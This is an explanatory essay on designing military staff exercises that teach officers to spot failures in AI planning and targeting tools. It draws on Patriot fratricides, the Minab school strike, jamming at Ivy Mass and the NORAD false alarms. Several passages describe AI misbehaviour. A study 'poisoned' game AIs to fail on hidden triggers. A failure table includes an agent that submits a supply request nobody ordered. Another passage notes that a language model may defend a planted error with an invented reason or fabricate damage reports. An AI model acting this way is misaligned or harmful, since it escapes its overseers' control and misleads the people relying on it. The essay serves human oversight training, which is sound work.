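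John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' part in the shootdowns at the Army's request. He argued that automation had turned Patriot operators into supervisors of a machine, while their training still consisted largely of drills. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, so requiring human approval did not prevent the error. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. Without the training, a crew that had learned to trust the system's label for a track would probably still have approved it.

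### The Navy's habits with Aegis

Kahn and her co-authors compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which can do much the same, including firing without human input, but is used differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the software could do it alone. The crew can also switch on automatic functions separately, for example letting the software send IFF queries while people decide what the object is.

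A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not answer. A missing IFF reply misled the Patriot crew. But the manual also says that the crew must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. With one minute and no other aircraft nearby, a Navy crew might have fired on the Tornado too.

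Having more people around a display doesn't guarantee more checking either. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. The experiments involved pilots, but an observer in a headquarters could also listen for reduced discussion before decisions.

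In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Designers who took all their injects from Patriot would teach people to doubt the machine, so at least one event in an exercise should have the tool correctly contradict what the staff expects to see.

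The comparison shows that the same kind of automation can fail its users in opposite ways. It cannot show which service has the safer method, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars, and ships and land batteries have different crews and equipment.

Most commanders would never sit at a Patriot display. Their part in the Tornado's loss came earlier, when a battery went into action without its communications equipment and one set of IFF codes. The procedures for returning aircraft also did not account for the batteries' positions or missile range. In an inject based on these failures, the staff's readiness tool could show every battery as fully equipped while the staff hear by radio that one has no data link. A good staff would notice and confirm the conflict, and the commander would then tighten that battery's rules for firing or route aircraft around it. The commander would have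 perhaps an hour to think, compared with the battery crew's one minute.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Designers of AI training will probably want to use the case, but the public evidence about it is much weaker than for Patriot. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation's findings were still unpublished. Most of what is public about them comes from unnamed officials.

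Some facts do not depend on those officials' accounts. The United States has not disputed responsibility, and weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have also said the Pentagon used Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

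People familiar with the investigation told reporters that an analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that they told Bloomberg that Maven helped staff cut target preparation from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same Bloomberg report.

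The software's role is disputed. Hindustan Times also reports that Palantir denies responsibility for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and sees no evidence that its software caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who agree. The officials' complaint about over-reliance is compatible with this, because users can expect working software to perform a check it was not designed to perform. Palantir later added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which shows that such a check is possible but not that its absence was a malfunction.

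Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's Claude, a language model used with Maven, contributed to the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that a model put the school on the target list.

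Reporters disagree about whether anyone warned the staff. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared old and new satellite images. But three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Staffs need practice in asking how old the evidence is without being prompted if Semafor is right, and in stopping for a warning while a senior officer is pressing for targets if CNN's sources are right. A designer can build both exercises without waiting for the official report, since old intelligence will mislead a staff whether or not the software was to blame.

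### Partial jamming at Ivy Mass

Ivy Mass was a US Army exercise in Colorado in May 2026 that tested the new NGC2 command network with the 4th Infantry Division. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) describes how a team playing the enemy attacked the division's communications. The enemy team had a dozen high-powered jammers, eleven cyber teams and equipment that imitated interference with satellite navigation.

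The enemy team did best when it jammed the network only partly. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed turned on their sensing equipment and dealt with the jamming. When the network was merely poor, they assumed their own equipment was faulty and started troubleshooting. One group debated whether it was being jammed and wrongly decided that it wasn't. Meanwhile, data arrived late or not at all, and troubleshooting took attention away from the fight. The enemy team also varied the jamming at random, which made the pattern harder to recognise.

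Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said that partly jamming a network was "actually more helpful than just shutting it down". In his judgement, a unit that loses its network completely will find a way around the problem, but one that suspects its own equipment won't put its full effort into solving it. His view comes from one exercise and concerns a network rather than an AI model, and the published account gives no count of missed messages or failed missions. Still, a planning tool on a poor network will work from late or missing data, and its users could easily blame the tool or themselves.

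The Army did not use white cards to simulate these attacks. Domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming, so it used other devices to reproduce the effects. The soldiers misjudged whether the enemy was jamming them, and a card reading "the enemy is jamming you" would have told them.

In the same exercise, an electronic warfare specialist in one brigade said that his portable equipment could not assess jamming on certain frequencies and that he needed help from the division. If an inject uses those frequencies, a brigade can discover the cause only by asking the division, so someone there has to be ready to answer. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, pointed to simpler responses, such as moving to higher ground when a unit senses interference. A staff can practise these while it waits for better equipment.

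### Ten failures and their cues

Hay wants units to be able to keep operating when AI is "wrong, slow, or silent". Exercise designers need finer categories than these, because each kind of wrong answer leaves different evidence. Examples without a named event are invented.

| Failure | Cue | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The tool stops or its screen goes blank | Plan by hand and tell other units what will be late | A planning tool goes offline for two hours |
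| Delay | Radio reports arrive before the tool shows the same events | Treat positions as old, use another channel and check for jamming | Partial jamming slows a unit's data, as at Ivy Mass |
| Stale data | The newest image or report behind an output is old | Hold the decision, get current evidence and look for other outputs from the same source | A target record describes a barracks that is now a clinic |
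| Misclassification | The object's route or behaviour also fits another identity | Get an independent identification, and wait if the threat allows | Patriot labels a descending Tornado as a missile |
| Invented content | Nobody can find the original report or sensor reading | Remove the item and check others from the same output | A summary cites a patrol that never took place |
| Misplaced confidence | A high score or exact figure rests on thin evidence | Ask what the score measures and judge the evidence itself | A tool gives 95 percent confidence to a launcher in one blurred image |
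| Conditions the model was not built for | The weather, terrain or traffic differs from what the designers assumed | Limit the tool to tasks that the difference does not affect | Patriot's automatic mode operates among thousands of friendly flights |
| Enemy deception | Different kinds of sensor disagree about the same object | Check with a source the enemy would find hard to fool in the same way, and warn other units | Decoy launchers look real from above but give off no heat |
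| Several tools sharing one error | The tools agree, but their answers trace back to one source | Count them as one source and find another | Three tools repeat the wrong weight limit for a bridge |
| Agent acting beyond its instructions | The records show an action that nobody ordered | Stop the agent, tell the commander and check what has changed | An agent told to draft a supply request also submits it |

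Many failures look alike at first. A vehicle might appear in the wrong place on the map because of a slow data link, an old database entry or false coordinates fed in by an enemy. The designer has to decide on the true cause beforehand and give the staff some way to tell it from the alternatives. Otherwise, the staff can only guess which cause is right.

### Ranking the candidates

Suppose a designer has listed fifteen possible injects and has time for four. Practice with a failure is worth most when the failure is likely, does serious harm, and would often escape people who could have caught it. As a rough formula:

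Value of practice = likelihood × harm × improvement in the chance of noticing

The last term is the difference between how often a trained staff could notice the failure in time and how often this staff would notice it now. It is zero if there is no evidence to find. It is also close to zero if everyone would notice the failure without training, as when a screen goes blank.

Designers should estimate how likely a failure is over a whole period of operations rather than in a single output. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If each target record independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a particular fault, a staff working at that pace would have about a 63 percent chance of encountering it at least once in a day. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about Patriot, whose units had so many chances to observe friendly aircraft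 that even very rare errors could kill someone.

Few headquarters can estimate these quantities precisely, so scores from 0 to 3 are enough. For likelihood, 1 could mean that the failure is possible but nobody has seen it, 2 that it has occurred in a similar system, and 3 that it has occurred in this tool or that the likely enemy is known to cause it. For harm, 1 is lost time, 2 is a failed mission, and 3 is the death of civilians or friendly troops. For noticing, 3 means the staff could find the evidence in time but probably wouldn't at present, and 0 means there is nothing to find. The scores below are for an imaginary air operations staff.

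| Possible inject | Likelihood | Harm | Noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target record is out of date, and a newer image is available on request | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Partial jamming delays the positions of friendly units | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| The readiness tool wrongly shows that a battery has its data link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| The planning tool goes offline | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| The air picture labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, with one minute to decide | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
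| A hidden flaw makes the tool rank targets badly, and no other evidence exists | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden flaw scores zero even though it could kill people. An exercise can't teach a staff to notice a flaw that leaves no trace, so the designer should report it to the engineers and to whoever decides how far to use the tool. The mislabelled aircraft scores low because a crew has so little time to notice the error. People have longer to notice the missing data link, which made a similar mistake more likely in 2003. When a dangerous failure gets a low score for noticing, the designer should look for an earlier point at which someone could have caught it.

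The scores are rough. A harm score of 3 does not mean three times as much harm as a score of 1, so a difference between 18 and 12 should not decide the choice of failure by itself. Two people who know the tool and the mission could score the list separately and discuss where they differ. Practising one function helps little with others, so the designer should take the highest-scoring failure for each important function rather than the top four overall. The designer should then add an event in which the tool correctly contradicts what the staff expect. A white card is enough to simulate total loss of the tool.

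### One objective in full

A usable training objective specifies the condition the trainees work in, the behaviour they should show and the standard they have to meet. An objective for the top-ranked inject might read as follows.

- Condition: In a command-post exercise, the targeting tool proposes twenty sites for attack, and the commander has to decide on them within two hours. Every record looks complete, and no warning appears. For three sites, the newest image in the tool is several years old, and a recent image shows that civilians now use the building. The imagery team can supply a recent image of any site within ten minutes, but only if someone asks.
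- Behaviour: Before asking for approval, the staff finds the date of the newest evidence for each site and requests a recent image where the evidence is old. It tells the commander about any conflict, checks the remaining records for the same fault and continues with the sound targets. The commander states which of the tool's outputs the staff may still use without a second source.
- Standard: The commander approves none of the three outdated sites. Within fifteen minutes of finding the first one, the staff has begun checking the others for the same fault. By the deadline, the commander has approved at least fifteen of the seventeen sound sites.

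The requirement to approve sound sites prevents a staff from passing by rejecting everything. The ten-minute wait for images makes checking take time, as it would in a real headquarters. Twenty requests must fit into two hours, so exercise control should confirm beforehand that the imagery team can handle several at once. Otherwise, the staff may fail because of a queue that the designer created.

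The numbers are only a starting point. A unit should use its own targeting rules to decide when evidence counts as old, and set the time limits to match the pace it expects in war. Before the exercise, a few officers who will not take part should try the task with the same records and imagery team. If none of them can find the outdated sites in two hours, the designer should make the evidence easier to reach or allow more time.

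## Building the failures into the simulation

An exercise with three outdated target records needs a tool that shows exactly those three at the right time while everything else works. Real software rarely fails on demand, so the organisers have to decide where to insert the fault between the sensor and the screen. Their choice affects what the staff will find when they start asking questions.

### Five places to introduce a fault

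Organisers could use any of five methods to produce a failure such as the plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud. The ratings below are rules of thumb rather than measurements.

| Where the fault goes | What the organisers do | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Keep the weather report from the tool, or give it yesterday's | High, because the tool's explanations and other plans reflect the same gap | Good if the same input always gives the same output, poor for many language models | A separate copy of the tool and its data, and a rehearsal |
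| The model | Alter the software so that it ignores cloud | High if the altered behaviour has a plausible cause | Very good when a fixed rule triggers the fault | Usually the highest: engineers, access to the model and fresh testing |
| Displayed output | Replace the tool's plan on the screen with a prepared one | Good on one screen, poor once someone opens another | Almost perfect | Low: a short script or program |
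| Communications link | Delay or drop the message that carries the weather | High for late and missing data | The settings repeat exactly, but the effects vary with the traffic | Network equipment and someone to protect safety messages |
| A hidden person | A controller in another room writes the tool's answers | Good in conversation, but slow | Low without a script | Little software, but a skilled person for every hour |

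Faults in the tool's input data usually remain the most convincing when trainees investigate them. If organisers withhold a weather report, staff who check which report the tool used will correctly conclude that it never received one. If organisers change only what the screen shows, the tool's log will contain a different plan, and an officer who checks it will discover that the display was altered for the exercise instead of finding the simulated fault.

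Some exercises already feed data into operational software. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the final exercise of the US Army's Civil Affairs course, in which the organisers update a layer of enemy activity on the students' digital map every day and the students have to work the new reports into their plans. The organisers used the layer for scenario events, but they could also use it to give a staff a report with the wrong date.

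Changing the model itself lets trainees discover a rule for when the AI fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers "poisoned" AI players to fail in certain situations. One AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the rule knew when not to use the AI, and could draw enemies out of that corner so that the AI kept working. But a rule about odd numbers is useful only in that game. A headquarters exercise should use a trigger that also exists in war, such as cloud or smoke.

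Adding faults to the link is a good way to simulate the partial jamming that confused soldiers at Ivy Mass. In an early trial, before anyone has paid for software, a hidden person can play the part of the AI, a method that designers of computer interfaces call the Wizard of Oz. The software at Nellis wrote ten plans in eight seconds. No person can write that fast, so the hidden controller should choose from prepared answers.

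### Building a surrogate model

When the organisers can't alter the real tool, they can build a surrogate. Exercise control already knows what each image shows, so a surrogate for an image classifier can label images without recognising them. It only has to give the right label or substitute a wrong one, and the hard part is deciding which labels should be wrong.

Suppose the real classifier is right 95 percent of the time in clear conditions, which account for 80 percent of its images, and 70 percent of the time in smoke, which accounts for the other 20 percent. Its overall accuracy is:

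0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

A designer who knows only a system's average accuracy might build a surrogate that is right 90 percent of the time in all conditions. Over 500 images, the surrogate and the real system would both make 50 errors, but the errors would be distributed differently across conditions.

| Condition | Images | Errors by the real classifier | Errors by the uniform surrogate |
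|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| Smoke | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 50 | 50 |

Now suppose the staff has time to check 100 images by hand, and that a check always reveals an error. With the real classifier, checking the smoky images removes 30 of the 50 errors and raises accuracy to 96 percent. With the uniform surrogate, checking any 100 images removes about ten errors and raises accuracy to only about 92 percent. A staff that trains on the uniform surrogate therefore has no reason to check smoky images first. It also sees twice as many errors in clear images as the real tool would make, which could teach it to waste time checking reliable output.

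The designer therefore needs the tool's accuracy in each condition. If the developer has no such figures, the organisers can run the tool on images with known answers and sort the errors themselves. If the true accuracy is 70 percent, a trial with 100 smoky images would estimate it to within about nine percentage points, which is close enough for training. The trial should also record which wrong labels the tool gives. A classifier may well mistake a fuel truck for a launcher but hardly ever for a ship, so a surrogate that picks wrong labels at random will make errors that anyone would catch.

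Many tools also display a confidence score. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes how to simulate both accurate and inflated scores. For accurate scores, the researchers drew a score between 50 and 95 percent for each problem and made the assistant's answer right with that probability. For inflated scores, they displayed the drawn score but used a lower, hidden probability to decide whether the answer was right. Under their formula, answers displayed at 95 percent confidence are right only about 80 percent of the time.

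If errors occur at random, a short exercise may not include any. For example, if a staff sees only five smoky images and each has a 30 percent chance of a wrong label, about one staff in six will see no wrong labels in smoke. Fixing the number of errors in advance avoids this. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a simulated AI that suggested the best target in five of eight trials, a poorer one in two and the worst in one. The order varied between participants, so everyone saw the same mix but nobody could learn the sequence from someone else.

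Trainees also need a fair chance to learn the pattern. In the 2022 study *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, people classified videos of blood vessels as flowing or stalled with the help of an AI assistant. When asked afterwards what kinds of error the assistant made, 72 percent did not know or were unsure. Of the 33 people whose assistant the researchers had tuned to make one kind of error more often, 21 thought it made both kinds equally often.

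Simpler failure patterns are easier to learn. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers inspect boxes with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about, for example, every blue square. Workers learned these error rules more easily when the rules had fewer conditions and no randomness. Real classifiers fail less predictably, so the surrogate's errors in smoke should be partly random, but its errors should not also depend on the time of day, the terrain and the type of camera.

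Showing the conditions the AI faces next to its output may help. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that people could better judge when to agree with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time if they had information about those conditions. The evidence is mixed, because in at least one of the study's analyses no factor significantly predicted how often people and the AI agreed. If the real tool does not show the conditions, the surrogate should not either, but the staff must be able to find them elsewhere.

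### Planting errors in summaries and plans

Language models are harder to control because they can answer the same question differently each time. A model instructed to include one mistake may make an obvious one, add another that nobody planned, or make none. Preparing the text in advance is safer.

The organisers begin with a dozen source reports that match the true situation in the exercise. They have the staff's usual model summarise these, and two people check the summary against the reports and correct it. The organisers then change one thing by hand, such as turning "possible" into "confirmed", swapping the strengths of two units or citing a report that does not exist. The rest of the text keeps the style the staff is used to.

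Leaving out a condition is a particularly useful error because every remaining word is true. Suppose a patrol reports that trucks can cross a ford until the evening rain. The summary says that trucks can cross the ford, and a plan drafted from it sends a supply convoy there at nine in the evening. Exercise control keeps a record of what is true and what it has changed:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
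| True situation | Rain begins at 18:00, and trucks cannot cross after 19:30 |
| Planted error | The summary leaves out "until the evening rain" |
| Where it appears | The 06:00 summary and the 09:00 convoy plan |
| Cue | The patrol's full report, which the summary links to, and the weather forecast |
| Who can find it | Intelligence and logistics officers, in about five minutes |
| Good response | Confirm with the patrol, move or reroute the convoy, and check the summary for other missing conditions |
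| Last useful moment | 17:00, when the convoy's route becomes final |

The cue should not depend on luck or specialist knowledge the staff lacks. As with the outdated target records, someone outside the design team should try the task first. If the tester finds a different error, the organisers can remove it or add it to the record.

A plan can also contain errors of its own. The same engineers might have to be at two bridges at noon, or a convoy might have to cover 60 kilometres in an hour on a road with a limit of 30 kilometres an hour. The staff can catch these errors by checking the plan by hand. An error inherited from a summary is harder to catch because the plan is internally consistent, so the staff has to trace the error back to the patrol's report.

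An officer who doubts the summary may ask the assistant whether it is correct. A live model that can read the patrol's report may correct the planted error immediately, or defend it with an invented reason. To prevent this, the organisers can restrict the assistant to prepared replies or have a hidden person write its replies. They can also plant the error in a source document so that the live model's answers stay consistent with it, but then the cue that reveals the error has to be in a different document.

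### Errors that nobody planned

Organisers also increasingly use AI to run exercises, and its mistakes do not appear in any record of planted errors. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students played a division staff in a two-week exercise. The corps headquarters above them was one Medical Service officer with little experience of targeting, so the faculty had a language model do much of the headquarters' work. Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes the result in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

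The model reported damage to enemy targets, issued daily updates for three divisions and produced events such as a mass migration behind the lines. When the organisers simulated a neighbouring division falling 12 hours behind, the model generated two new intelligence questions for the staff about a possible gap between units. The organisers fed the model's summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged twenty pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years.

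Weist considers the longer products a gain, but warns that such models can invent plausible damage reports and that officers short of time may accept them. He gives no count of errors. The officer in charge was not an expert in the subjects the model wrote about, so some errors could have gone unnoticed.

Accidental errors can ruin an assessment. Suppose the model reports that artillery has destroyed a rocket battery that is still intact in the simulation. A student who questions the report is right, but an assessor with only the list of planned errors would mark the student down for rejecting sound output. If the report goes back into the model the next morning, the model's forecasts will also omit the battery.

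Corson and Kuemmerlein's rule is that AI output is a draft until a person releases it. Before release, that person should compare it with the simulation and the record of the true situation, and no AI summary should enter that record unchecked. If a controller finds an accidental error after release, exercise control can correct it, change the scenario to make it true, or keep it as an inject if the staff has a fair way to detect it. In each case, exercise control should log the error as accidental and credit anyone who noticed it.

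Checking takes time that organisers hoped to save. At three minutes a page, checking a twenty-page summary takes an hour. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs large exercises for the alliance, is under orders to cut the number of people it needs. Its commander said that AI could reduce the 250 people who assess a major exercise afterwards to 20 or 30 (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). If the smaller team also relies on AI for its scenario, it will have fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes.

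### When a test looked like an attack

An exercise that plants false information can also mislead people outside it. This happened, without any AI, on 9 November 1979 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks. Its screens showed a test scenario as a real mass attack.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*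 (2012).

Officers began to see contradictions within about a minute. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, not through NORAD's computers. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites had not confirmed any launches. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to conclude that the attack was false, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

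Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure "could not be replicated". Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls a distortion.

Brown assured Carter that a repeat was impossible under a new rule, which barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Four months later, test data was taken for real data twice more, by other routes, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a radar site under test treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch at a ground station in Australia ended up in the wrong position. For the second test,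 the organisers had given all participants 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights and kept everyone on an open voice line, so they recognised the mistake at once. No forces reacted on either day.

NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Few exercise budgets would cover that, but advance notice and an open voice line cost almost nothing.

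*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that NORAD checked its communication lines with messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Afterwards it gave the line check a different format and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Exercise control needs a similar display, showing exactly what each exercise tool sends and to whom.

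### Keeping the exercise inside its limits

AI tools make exercise labels easier to lose. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a commentary in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third proposes a response. The exercise label disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent products that all come from one invented event.

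A summary will probably omit an exercise label that appears only in a document's header. The organisers should put the label in the text of every paragraph and in a data field that other systems can check, so that a live targeting database rejects any record carrying it. They should also run labelled documents through the staff's own AI tools to check that the label appears in the output. Fictional countries used to provide some protection, but NATO now names Russia in its exercises and bases them on real war plans.

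Exercise tools need separate accounts that cannot write to live databases or send orders to units outside the exercise, and that expire when it ends. Telling an agent in its prompt that everything is "exercise only" will not stop it from acting on live systems it can access. If real units take part, the tool's permissions should list exactly which actions it may trigger. The organisers should plant false records only in a copy of the data, since a forgotten one could mislead a real targeting staff months later.

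Anyone who sees exercise data in the wrong place should be able to stop the exercise with an agreed phrase. Exercise control then cuts the tools' outgoing connections and disables their accounts before it looks for the cause, because a task an agent started may continue in another system after the agent stops. Next, it traces what the tools sent and notifies the recipients. Real emergencies need a different phrase, because staff who expect planted faults might dismiss a real warning as another inject.

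Eurasia Review recommends testing these limits. Before the exercise, the organisers can remove a label, replay an old briefing and send a simulated order towards a protected system, then measure what got through and how quickly they regained control.

### Keeping the failure library current

Organisers who run several exercises will build up a library of failures, but a software update can immediately make it out of date. Worse, a staff may have learned a lesson that is no longer true.

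Bansal and colleagues tested this with their box-inspection game. Workers earned four cents for accepting a right answer from the AI, lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one and got nothing if they had the computer work out the answer instead. At first the AI was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average. Workers could profit only by learning when it failed. Halfway through 150 boxes, an update raised its accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better after the update if it brought no new errors, but if it introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust the AI, they did worse than with the old, less accurate version.

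The same could happen with the smoke classifier. Suppose a new version makes 5 errors in the 100 smoky images and 35 in the 400 clear ones, mostly on vehicles under camouflage nets. The new version is right 92 percent of the time, up from 90. But a staff that still uses its 100 checks on the smoky images now corrects 5 errors instead of 30, and its final accuracy falls from 96 percent to 93.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In their tests on retrained models, the score fell as low as 40 percent for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, even though its overall performance had improved. Those were simple models from 2019, so the figure is weak evidence about today's tools. The comparison is still useful because each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a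 candidate for the next exercise.

Every entry in the library should therefore record the version that produced the failure, the input and settings, and the date it was last reproduced. After an update, the organisers rerun the entries, several times each for a language model, and mark which failures persist. They also test a fixed set of cases that the old version handled correctly, because the new errors will appear in those cases. A surrogate also needs new error rates after each update.

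The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new models may leave a unit too little time to retest the whole library. The unit can start with the failures that depend on the model's own behaviour. Old imagery, late messages and false reports will usually still work after an update, though the organisers should still check that the new version responds to them the same way. A newer model might flag to the staff that an image is four years old. The inject would then need a fault that the model does not detect.

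## Deciding how often failures occur and what trainees are told

A unit with a library of tested failures still has to decide how many to use and what to tell trainees about them beforehand. If the tool fails as rarely in the exercise as it does in service, some trainees will never see it fail. If it fails much more often, they may leave believing it is unreliable and spend the next month rechecking correct output.

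### What trainees see at a realistic error rate

Suppose each trainee works through 40 recommendations, and each recommendation has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

About 13 percent of trainees would therefore see no error and about 14 percent would see four or more, so an assessor could not fairly compare their scores.

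Practice seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have met, and each kind is rarer than errors overall. If half the errors are wrong routes and half are wrong fuel figures, about 36 percent of trainees will never see a wrong route. The problem grows as the tool improves. At a 1 percent error rate, two-thirds of trainees would see no errors in 40 recommendations, and an exercise would need about 300 recommendations to give each trainee a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

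The simplest remedy is to raise the error rate. At 25 percent, trainees would see ten errors on average, and almost all would see at least one. But they would also learn to expect that many errors, which could affect how they use the tool afterwards.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so a check makes sense only if it saves more than it costs on average. A staff should check a recommendation when:

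p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the staff accepts the error, and c is the loss caused by doing the check. L and c have to be in the same unit.

Suppose a tool plans routes for supply convoys. A wrong route wastes 40 minutes, and checking a route against the map takes 2 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors. At a 5 percent error rate, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. Checking saves time overall only when the error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 40), or 6.25 percent. A trainee who has learned to expect a 25 percent error rate expects each check to save 8 minutes and will check every route.

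In this example, the trainee's mistake wastes only 0.4 minutes per unnecessary check on average, or 16 minutes over 40 routes. If the real error rate were 1 percent, checking all 40 routes would waste about 67 minutes. An inflated error rate therefore does the most harm when the real tool is very accurate or when checks are slow.

The result is different when a wrong recommendation could kill people. Suppose a target record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of date, and a recent image takes ten minutes to arrive. With d still at 0.8, the check is worthwhile if the loss is greater than 10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 12,500 minutes, or about five working weeks. Any commander would value the lives of children in a school at more than five weeks of staff time, so the staff should check every such record, however reliable the tool seems. A trainer who praised quick target approvals to discourage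 overcorrection would be teaching a dangerous habit.

Delay can also kill, though. When a Patriot crew believes a missile will land within a minute, both c and L are large, and the rule doesn't help without an estimate of each.

The rule also shows why trainees need to know under what conditions a tool tends to fail as well as how often. The image classifier in the surrogate example was wrong 5 percent of the time in clear conditions and 30 percent of the time in smoke. With the convoy example's values for the other terms, a check would save 1.6 minutes on a clear image and 9.6 minutes on a smoky one, so the staff should check only the smoky ones. A trainee who knew only the overall error rate of 10 percent would expect each check to save 3.2 minutes and check every image.

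This lets designers show more errors without making the tool seem worse than it is. In a normal set of 40 images, 32 are clear and 8 are smoky, and the classifier makes four errors on average. With 20 of each, it makes seven. The trainees get more practice, but the tool is as reliable in each condition as it would be in service. The organisers only have to explain that the exercise contains more smoke than usual.

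Nobody has a good value for p when a tool is new. The rule therefore undervalues early checks, because each one also helps show how reliable the tool is. Later, the staff can check a random sample, perhaps one route in ten, to see whether the error rate has changed. The value of d can also be misleading. Some of the Berlin students opened the right readings and still missed the contradiction, so a careless check may take as much effort as a careful one and find far less.

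### Why rare errors are easy to miss

When errors are rare, people can also become worse at catching them. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, among other objects. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) compared searches for common and rare targets. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

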